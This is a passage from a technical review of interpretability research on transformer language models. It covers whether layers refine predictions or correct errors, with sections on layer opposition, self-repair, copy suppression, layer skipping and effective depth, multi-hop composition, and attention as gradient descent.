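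In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers found middle layers full of such material. Their Jacobian lens has the same form as the tuned lens, but they don't train its matrix to match the model's output. Instead, they measure how a small change at one layer alters the final vectors, at that position and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers while the model wrote out the numbers. The predicted next token dominated only in the last few layers, and the lens output was mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

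A tuned lens tends to hide this kind of content because it is trained only to reproduce the model's output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it skips over intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does. The predictions it produces can therefore improve smoothly from layer to layer even when the model's middle layers are mostly doing something else.

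The Jacobian lens also has weaknesses. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average over many texts may not describe what happens in any one of them. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tried to reproduce the method on GPT-2 and ran into the familiar problem of common tokens. One version scored well, but its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts.

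## Layers that reverse or compensate for earlier layers

A lens reads the residual stream after each layer, so it can't easily show whether a layer added something new or undid what an earlier layer had written. Comparing the layers' contributions is more direct. Two layers' contributions should be unrelated or point in similar directions if each layer adds new material or strengthens what is already there, but if a layer corrects the one before it, part of its contribution should point opposite to that layer's.

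### Neighbouring layers oppose each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for such opposition in seven families of openly available models. They ran the models on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers at each token. (Patrawala and colleagues first presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.)

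The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. It typically lay between −0.3 and −0.15 and went as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly similar. If two contributions have the same length and a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This cancelling accounts for only 4% of the second contribution's squared length, so most of that contribution does something other than cancel the first.

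A value this far from zero is unlikely to arise by chance. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the similarity is 1/64, or about 0.016. Real contributions occupy far fewer directions, so the researchers also compared neighbouring layers at different tokens, where one layer can't be responding to the other. Those similarities averaged near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The similarities at matching tokens had two peaks, at about −0.2 and +0.1. The researchers counted anything below −0.1, roughly where the two groups separate, as a correction.

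Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, might explain the exceptions, since both designs allow for it. But the families differ in many other ways too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a 2025 paper that compared each layer's output with the whole residual stream, also found a change from erasing to strengthening around the middle of the network.

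GPT-2 is also the model in which nostalgebraist first saw predictions improve from layer to layer. So a model's predictions can improve gradually without neighbouring layers systematically opposing each other.

The pattern develops during pretraining. In the published intermediate versions of OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining. At 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce it, and neither does fine-tuning on feedback, which happens after pretraining.

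Some tokens set off more corrections than others. In 79,000 tokens of text written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the model's 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and brackets also had high averages, while the marker that opens every text had no corrections. Patrawala and colleagues propose that the high-scoring tokens are those whose meaning depends on context, as "4" does when it might be a date, a price or part of a longer number. They proposed this after seeing the list, which also has "well", "make" and "City" near the top. A better check compared tokens with different amounts of preceding text, and found about one more correction per token for every additional 1,000 tokens of context.

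### Changing what the earlier layer wrote

Two layers could oppose each other without either affecting the other, if both respond to the same text in opposite ways. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues changed the earlier layer's contribution and recorded what the next layer did. They added αa to the next layer's input, where a is the earlier layer's contribution and α ranged from −1 (which removes the contribution) through 0 (no change) to 1 (which doubles it).

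The opposition, measured by cosine similarity, grew almost linearly with α but started to weaken at much larger values. Removing the contribution altogether made the similarity positive in some layers, especially early ones, so the next layer was partly supplying what was missing. The published curves cover only five randomly chosen tokens per layer, but they show that the next layer's output depends on how much the earlier layer wrote.

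That dependence meets half of the third test. In predictive coding, the correction grows in proportion to the error. Here, increasing the earlier contribution increases the opposition, but there is no evidence so far that the earlier contribution was an error.

The next step was to find out which parts of the contribution the following layer opposed. For this they used the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a layer's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Averaging this table with its transpose gives a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the amount by which the layer's output moves along a direction when its input moves one unit along it. Suppose the earlier layer adds 3 units along some direction:

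| Eigenvalue | Next layer's response | What remains of the 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | 4.5 |

An eigenvalue of −1 means that the next layer cancels the earlier layer's contribution one for one. The researchers examined 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other, using the 50 directions that held the largest shares of the earlier contribution in each case. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the next layer removed some parts of the contribution and strengthened others. In 50 comparison cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around zero.

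This selectivity counts against the explanation that each layer only trims excess output from the layer before, since trimming would shrink everything by a similar proportion. The excess might arise because each layer receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream, which doesn't preserve the original vector's length. Without that length, a layer might need to write too much for its output to have a reliable effect. However, the opposition also appeared in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place the rescaling step differently.

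The eigenvalues describe only small changes, and the approximation was off by about 5% even when the researchers altered the earlier contribution by less than a tenth. More importantly, a layer can have an eigenvalue of −1 and still preserve the information. If the earlier layer adds (3, 0) and the next layer responds with (−3, 3), the total is (0, 3), which is the same amount in a new direction. A layer that turned every vector in this plane by 90 degrees would have an eigenvalue of −1 for both directions and would lose nothing, because averaging the Jacobian with its transpose hides whatever the layer writes at right angles to its input. Trained models do move information into new directions. For example, the line-break mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku twists the curve that holds the character count. Some of the information that appears to be deleted may therefore be re-encoded.

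### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest an interpretation they call "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which can gather more context through attention, removes the ones that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". A layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as possible sizes for the number. The next layer would then attend to the earlier digits, cancel "hundred" and "thousand", and keep "million".

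If this is right, it is a kind of refinement, and a more interesting one than steady movement towards the answer. The explanation fits the selectivity, the higher counts for numbers and punctuation, and the rise with context length. But the researchers say they did not test it. They did not identify what the cancelled directions represented, so they can't say whether the next layer removed wrong candidates or right ones.

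Clearing memory that is no longer needed would also produce cancellation. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a mathematical study of what transformers can compute, proves that a layer can delete a stored vector by reading it and writing its negative. Such a layer would have an eigenvalue of −1 in that direction, whether or not the stored content was correct.

Patrawala and colleagues reply that if a layer's output were a temporary result, any later layer could delete it, and deleting it later would let more layers use it. Yet the deletion nearly always comes in the very next layer. This favours their reading somewhat, but it isn't decisive, because a result that only the next layer needs could be deleted as soon as that layer has used it.

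### What happens when a component is missing

In the experiment above, removing a layer's contribution led the next layer to supply part of it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already reported similar compensation on a larger scale. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. One layer at a time, they replaced the attention component's output with its output on unrelated prompts.

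They then compared the component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output raises the score of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the component is replaced. If later layers also relied on the component, the total effect should be larger. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, because later layers changed what they did when the component was replaced.

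Two changes accounted for this. In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, which gave the hydra effect its name, after the monster that grew new heads. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. The size of the direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

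The MLPs can contribute to this compensation without the model detecting any damage. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The later component follows the same rule in both cases, although the network appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how general the effect is. They replaced single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. Self-repair appeared in every model family they tried, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, the amount restored could range from almost nothing at one token to more than the original effect at another.

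Part of the compensation came from the model's final rescaling rather than from later layers, and is hard to see as correction of any kind. Before producing its scores, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger, including their support for the right token. By a rough estimate, this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of models where only the rescaling comes after them.

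Another part came from small groups of neurons that behaved like the subtracting component above. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda connect these findings to iterative inference. In their short version, each layer reduces the error against the true next token, which can't be literally right because no layer has access to that token. Their more detailed version doesn't require that access. In it, an early component adds a marker to the residual stream indicating that a task, such as copying a name, needs to be done. The first head able to do the task does it and adds a signal that it is done, and later heads with the same ability stay inactive. Removing the first head leaves the marker in place, and a later head does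 the task instead.

In support, they describe heads that repress themselves. When they tripled the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's own input, the head contributed less to the score. Other heads reinforced themselves. However, heads that look up the previous token or continue a repeated sequence didn't seem to have replacements, and many known circuits need particular layers to act in a particular order. At most, then, some jobs in the network work like this. A "still to do" marker is also weaker than a prediction error, because it needn't measure how far the current prediction is from any target.

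### Copy suppression

An attention head near the top of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, is the clearest case of a component that acts on the model's running prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) illustrates it with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", because words that have already appeared are likely to appear again. The head attends to "love" in the phrase and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

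The researchers checked both steps in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a residual stream that predicts a given token makes the head attend more to that token than to any other. For 84.70%, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except these two steps, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the output over general web text.

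Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and stops just before naming the person Mary gives something to, three heads copy the name "John" to the output, and suppressing heads partly oppose them. Removing the three copying heads left less to suppress, and two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair.

This is good evidence for the first test, since later computation uses a prediction that earlier layers have formed. The head also compares a prediction with the text, which brings it closer to predictive coding than anything else in this section. But an error unit is inactive when the prediction matches the observation, while this head is most active when the predicted token matches one in the text. The earlier "love" is also not an observation of the word being predicted. The head applies a learned rule that tokens predicted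 by copying tend to get too much probability, which lowers the average error without measuring the error in any particular case.

### Standing opposition or a response to damage?

Several studies in 2026 have examined whether compensation is a reaction to damage or a rule that is always in force. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dormant backups. In the name-copying task, removing GPT-2 Small's three main copying heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads took over.

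To find such backups, they measured the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and with the three main heads already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% figure dropped to about 40%, so the backups are specific to this circuit.

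Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the intervention. Removing a component tests only one altered value, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. To tell these apart, the researchers studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers moved those neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they would have for the opposite verdict.

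Of 81 later directions that these neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable linear response. Of those, 52 opposed the neurons' signal (a negative slope) and 16 reinforced it (a positive slope). Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at settings in between. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, though the tasks and measures differ. The study covers one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the share of opposing directions may differ elsewhere.

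Both accounts probably describe real effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia 410M, one after another. Copy suppression faded almost to nothing, as expected of a mechanism that routinely opposes earlier heads, while the contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads did not trigger the backup response, so the backup heads must be reacting to some other consequence of the removal.

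### Is any of this a prediction error?

In the worked example of predictive coding, each update added 0.2 × (4 − 2s), or 0.8 − 0.4s, to the estimate s. Raising s by 1 lowers the update by 0.4, so the update has an eigenvalue of −0.4. An error-correcting system would therefore show opposition to its current estimate, and the negative eigenvalues in language models are compatible with such a system.

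They are equally compatible with memory clearing, where the update is −s and the result is always zero. In error correction, the update also includes a term that depends on the observation, which here is 0.8. If the observation were 6 instead of 4, the update would be 1.2 − 0.4s, and the estimate would settle at 3 instead of 2.

When Patrawala and colleagues removed a contribution, the next layer compensated by pushing the other way, which hints at a target other than zero. The same could happen if that layer added a fixed amount of its own and also cancelled part of what it received. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted have this form, a constant plus a negative slope, but one can rewrite any such line as a correction towards the point where it crosses zero, so the algebra can't distinguish the two explanations. These experiments mainly varied the earlier output. To show that the layer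 compares that output with a target, one would also have to hold the output fixed and vary the evidence.

An experimenter could use the number example to distinguish memory clearing from propose-and-reject. They could take two texts, one with "1,808,202" and one with "808,202", find the direction that stands for "million" at the token "202", and add the same amount of it to the earlier layer's contribution in both texts. If the next layer is clearing memory, it should remove the same amount from both. If propose-and-reject is right, the layer should remove "million" only from the second text. In that case, the difference should disappear when the experimenter blocks the next layer's attention to the leading "1" and erases whatever earlier layers had already copied from it.

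A layer could pass that test by simply suppressing "million", so a test for prediction error would need to vary the amount of "million" from none to far too much. An error-correcting layer should add to it when there is too little, remove some when there is too much, and do nothing at a balance point that depends on the text. Some neurons should encode the difference between the amount present and the balance point, and changing their activity directly should change the layer's update in proportion.

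## Skipping layers to test what depth is used for

Opposition between neighbouring layers accounts for only a small part of what those layers write. To find out what the rest is for, researchers have skipped, swapped and deleted whole layers.

A transformer could use its depth in two broad ways. Its layers could compose, with later layers using intermediate results from earlier ones to compute something new. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model could first find Texas and then look up its capital. Alternatively, the model could reach an answer partway through its layers and use the remaining layers to make small adjustments to it. A model's effective depth is the number of layers that compute new results rather than adjust the final probabilities.

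Skipping a layer should change what a later layer writes if the later layer uses the earlier one's result, but not if the two make independent adjustments. However, skipping can't distinguish composition from error correction, because a correction also depends on what came before. In the worked example of predictive coding, the first two updates to the estimate were 0.4 and 0.24. Without the first update, the error would still be 2 at the next step, so the second update would be 0.4, two-thirds larger than 0.24. Successive correction therefore predicts that a skip will change what later layers write, and independence among layers would be evidence against it.

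### Deleting, swapping and pruning

In early experiments of this kind, researchers looked only at the model's output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones, then tested the altered models on a million tokens of text. They kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors.

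Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these and other measurements. Early layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build a description of the context but make little progress towards a prediction. From about the halfway point, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common. In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them. On this account, the model adjusts its prediction mainly in the second half of its layers. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

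Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of layers with the smallest angle between the vector entering it and the vector leaving it, then fine-tuned the model a little to compensate. Llama 2 70B kept most of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, until about half its layers were gone. Its accuracy then dropped abruptly to chance. The same drop came after removing about 35% of the layers in Mistral 7B and about 20% in the Qwen models.

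The robustness didn't extend to every task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as it lost any layers. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage, since a model whose probabilities have shifted still gets full marks if the right letter remains the most probable. The loss on ordinary text rose steadily as layers were removed, even after the repair.

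These results show that many layers are dispensable for some purposes, but not why. A model could keep working without a layer because that layer made only a small independent adjustment, or because later layers compensated for its absence. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the later layers.

### What happens to the later layers

Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts skipped layers to test what depth is used for in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of their tests used only ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems.

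They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

Some of the decline in layers' relative contributions follows from the architecture. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) proves that in the usual design, which rescales each layer's input but not the stream, the output grows with depth. Each later layer therefore adds to a larger vector. If every contribution had length 1 and was at right angles to the others, the next contribution would be half as long as the stream after four layers, but only an eighth as long after 64. This decline is gradual, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway through the layers.

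The change from erasing to strengthening occurs at about the same depth as the drop. Contributions tend to point against the stream in the later part of the first half and along it in the second half. Csordás and colleagues note that if a layer strengthens existing content and also writes something new at right angles to it, this measure shows only the strengthening.

For the skipping test, they ran each problem through the model normally and then again with one layer's output set equal to its input. If F(l) is the contribution of a later layer l in the normal run, and F′(l) its contribution in the altered run, the relative change is:

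change(l) = |F′(l) − F(l)| / |F(l)|

A value of zero means that the skip did not change what the later layer wrote. The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and problems so that even a rarely used dependence would count.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore matter for the current token but hardly affect one another. This is possible because the output matrix is applied to the sum of all contributions, so each layer can shift the result without any other layer using its output.

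The measure covers the whole contribution, so it could miss a small but important response. In the self-repair experiments, late layers changed their effect on the score of a single token when an earlier component was missing. A layer could do that while nearly all of its contribution stayed the same.

Csordás and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the results of late layers for later tokens. They skipped a layer only at tokens up to a randomly chosen point and measured the effect only on tokens after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on these future tokens, apart from a few at the top. The architecture again explains part of this, since layer 70's output at one token can reach only the ten layers above it at later tokens, but even those layers barely changed.

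They also applied the logit lens. Its readings began to approach the final output at about the same depth, measured by both KL divergence and overlap in the five most likely tokens. This fits the idea that the second half adjusts the probabilities, but it is weaker evidence than the skipping test because the logit lens decodes early layers poorly.

The same division appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and less strongly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers did not seem to build on one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model began to combine that information only around layer 40. The researchers caution that other model families may behave differently.

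### Harder problems and larger models

If models compose results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. To check this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l) on future tokens:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a three-layer model with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the depth score would be 1.67. If the effects were 1, 2 and 3, it would be 2.33.

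They computed the score on 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of harder maths problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

Another test replaced the vector at one token with an uninformative average and recorded the layer after which the replacement no longer affected the answer. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers needed for later steps stopped mattering at about the same depth as those needed for the first step, around the middle of the model. If the model carried out the steps in successive layers, the numbers for later steps should have kept mattering into deeper layers.

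The researchers say they can't explain how models solve such problems without using more depth. The architecture allows models to use more depth, since small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They paired every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) with every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers), and for each pair trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. If the larger model used its extra layers to compute new kinds of results, some of those layers should have been hard to predict. Instead, layers tended to match best at the same relative depth (layer 7 of 28 is at the same relative depth as layer 12 of 48). They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps.

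The researchers tested only one pair of models, and some of the match is unsurprising. Two models that receive the same tokens and are trained to predict the same text should resemble each other near the input and output, whatever they do in between. The extra layers also have some value, since deeper models scored better on benchmarks across 132 openly available models, even after accounting for width.

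*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines effective depth in three ways: the layer where contributions switch from erasing to strengthening, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives each layer as a fraction of total depth for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

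| Model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Each measure is fairly stable across model sizes, although the two based on the lens rise slightly. But the measures give different values. In the 32B model, the layers that only adjust the output make up 27% of the stack by the first measure and 5% by the last. So the evidence supports a roughly constant ratio better than it supports any particular value for effective depth.

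Task difficulty made little difference. For the base 32B model, the first measure was 0.69 on HellaSwag and 0.73 on both GSM8K and AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition. The ratio also did not rise in versions of the models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. On GSM8K, it was 0.67 for the fine-tuned 32B model and 0.73 for its base model. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write more text, not because they do deeper computation for each token.

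They also acknowledge that their lens measures are unstable. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the effective depth under the KL measure was layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. The threshold is half the highest divergence in any layer, so a single extreme value near the bottom of the stack could produce the layer 1 estimate.

### Do easy cases finish earlier?

These findings may be compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that predictions of function words settled in fewer layers than predictions of nouns and verbs, although the two seem to conflict. Gupta and colleagues compared tokens within a text, whereas the two depth studies compared whole problems and combined their measurements over many tokens. Solutions to both easy and competition problems contain words like "the" and "so". An average over all the tokens in a solution could therefore stay the same even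 if one crucial token needed many more layers.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions with one-token answers. Each question is based on a story that describes a chain of family relations. In a short story, for example, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The chains had between two and ten relations, with 100 stories for each length.

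In most of the smaller models, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. Low accuracy on long chains could make the rise harder to see, but the total probability of family words, which doesn't depend on getting the answer right, also rose earlier for short chains. Curth and colleagues call the evidence limited.

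The effect was clearer after the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The larger models then took more layers to reach the answer for longer chains, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers changed only the attention weights, and only slightly, the models kept their language ability and generalised to longer chains, but the lens did not show them using more layers for longer chains. A transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for harder cases, though ordinary language modelling may limit how far it does so.

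Layers can also keep changing the vector after an early prediction. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer of Pythia 410M rotated the residual stream vector. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each rotated it by a similar small angle. The vectors for the remaining tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early.

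The later changes also don't always improve the answer. In nearly all of Curth and colleagues' models, the probability of family words dipped in the final layers. For chains of ten relations, the lens's accuracy in Phi-4-Reasoning reached 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank. The researchers suspect this is partly because the stories weren't in the model's usual chat format.

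### Circuits that chain steps

The strongest evidence that layers do more than adjust a prediction comes from cases where researchers have traced the intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

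The researchers then tested this chain in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore composed the two steps, using the result of the earlier one in the later one.

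The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model didn't rely on the chain alone. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

Other studies show why chaining facts within one forward pass is difficult. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on chained questions looked up the intermediate answers one by one across successive layers, and proved that this method needs more layers for longer chains. *Back Attention* (2025) measured how late the first step finishes in some two-step questions that fail for this reason. The model stored the knowledge for looking up the second fact in layers 20 to 31, but the intermediate answer did not appear until layer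 28.

Even a simple chain can be hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could work out a birth year by way of another person, and most did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and it mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added.

Questions with more hops don't always require more steps, either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied vectors from Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt and looked at which answers the model then produced. For four-hop questions from MQuAKE, the final answer could be read at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer could be read at the question's subject only from layer 5.6. They found no such reversal for two-hop questions. They propose that the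 model recalls several likely answers early and selects among them later.

This weakens one of the main results on depth. Csordás and colleagues also used MQuAKE, and if a model can recall a likely answer to a four-hop question directly, its depth score need not rise with the number of hops. The flat scores could then be due to shortcuts in the questions as much as to an inability to compose.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, looked for composition without choosing a task. For two layers, they compared what the later one writes after the earlier one has run with what it would write if the earlier one were missing:

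U = F(later)( h + F(earlier)(h) ) − F(later)(h)

They extended this to groups of up to six neighbouring layers by subtracting everything that smaller groups could account for. This leaves only the part that appears when all the layers in the group run together. They then divided the length of this remainder by the length of the last layer's actual contribution. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage.

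In Pythia 6.9B, this ratio rose from 0.30 before training to 0.54 after it for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. Deleting the joint component of three layers multiplied the model's perplexity by as much as 809, while deleting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. Deleting the joint component raised perplexity more than deleting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, although the gap was sometimes small. In Amber 7B, deleting the joint component for groups of four multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector.

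Training therefore makes layers depend on one another, so they can't all be making independent adjustments. In Pythia 410M, this dependence was concentrated in the early part of the middle layers, which fits the results for Llama. In Amber 7B, the strongest joint effects were near the top, in layers 27 to 30 of 32, so late layers aren't independent in every model. Kim and Lim examined only neighbouring layers, and skipping layers puts the model into states it wouldn't normally reach.

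Their measure would also detect error correction. It would give two-thirds for the second update in the number example, which is as large as many of the values they report.

### What refinement means in the late layers

Layers can improve a prediction together without correcting one another's errors. Suppose four people estimate a length, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The average of their estimates has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, even though nobody knows what the others got wrong. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that most layers of language models work roughly like this, because the layers are similar and their errors partly cancel.

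Their argument rests on how the loss changes with depth. Averaging twice as many independent estimates halves the mean squared error, so if layers work by averaging, the part of the loss that depends on depth should be inversely proportional to depth. They fitted separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data to about 200 models from an earlier DeepMind study. The depth term was inversely proportional to depth raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the expected power of 1.

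The researchers found that small steps along a smooth path can produce the same relationship in toy networks under some conditions. They prefer averaging as an explanation partly because neighbouring layers' contributions point in largely unrelated directions, whereas successive steps along a smooth path should point in similar ones. Their account can't apply to every layer, given the circuits and Kim and Lim's joint effects, but it fits the late layers of Llama well.

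In those layers, "refinement" means that many layers make largely independent adjustments to the next-token probabilities. Together, these adjustments usually bring the prediction closer to the final output. But a layer can make one without any signal of errors in the previous layers' predictions, so this kind of refinement doesn't meet the third test, which requires updates that depend on an error.

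Layers may still be correcting errors very gradually. If each layer removed only 5% of the remaining error, skipping one would make the next layer's correction about 5% larger, a change so small that the layers could easily seem independent. Over the following 30 layers, however, these increases would add up to 79% of the skipped correction. An experimenter could therefore skip a late layer and add up how far all the later layers move in the direction of its missing contribution. They should gradually make up for that contribution if they are correcting the remaining error, but leave most of it missing if their adjustments are independent.

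## Attention as a step of gradient descent

Attention is a better candidate for error correction than the joint refinement of a prediction by a transformer's late layers, which can happen without measuring how wrong the prediction is. Under certain conditions, one attention layer does the same arithmetic as one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by moving their weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The data for this step are examples in the prompt, along with their correct answers. The layer can therefore compute how wrong its predictions for these examples are, which it can't do for the next token.

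### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model that receives the text "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" will usually continue with "maison", although the prompt never mentions French. This is called in-context learning, and GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, so any learning has to happen in the activations during the forward pass.

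Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that attention does this learning by gradient descent. They studied linear regression, a much simpler task than translation. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and targets that follow a hidden rule, y = Wx, and ends with a query, an input whose target is missing. W differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

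The textbook method starts with some W and lowers the average squared error over the N examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ |y(i) − W x(i)|²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by:

ΔW = (η/N) Σ (y(i) − W x(i)) x(i)ᵀ

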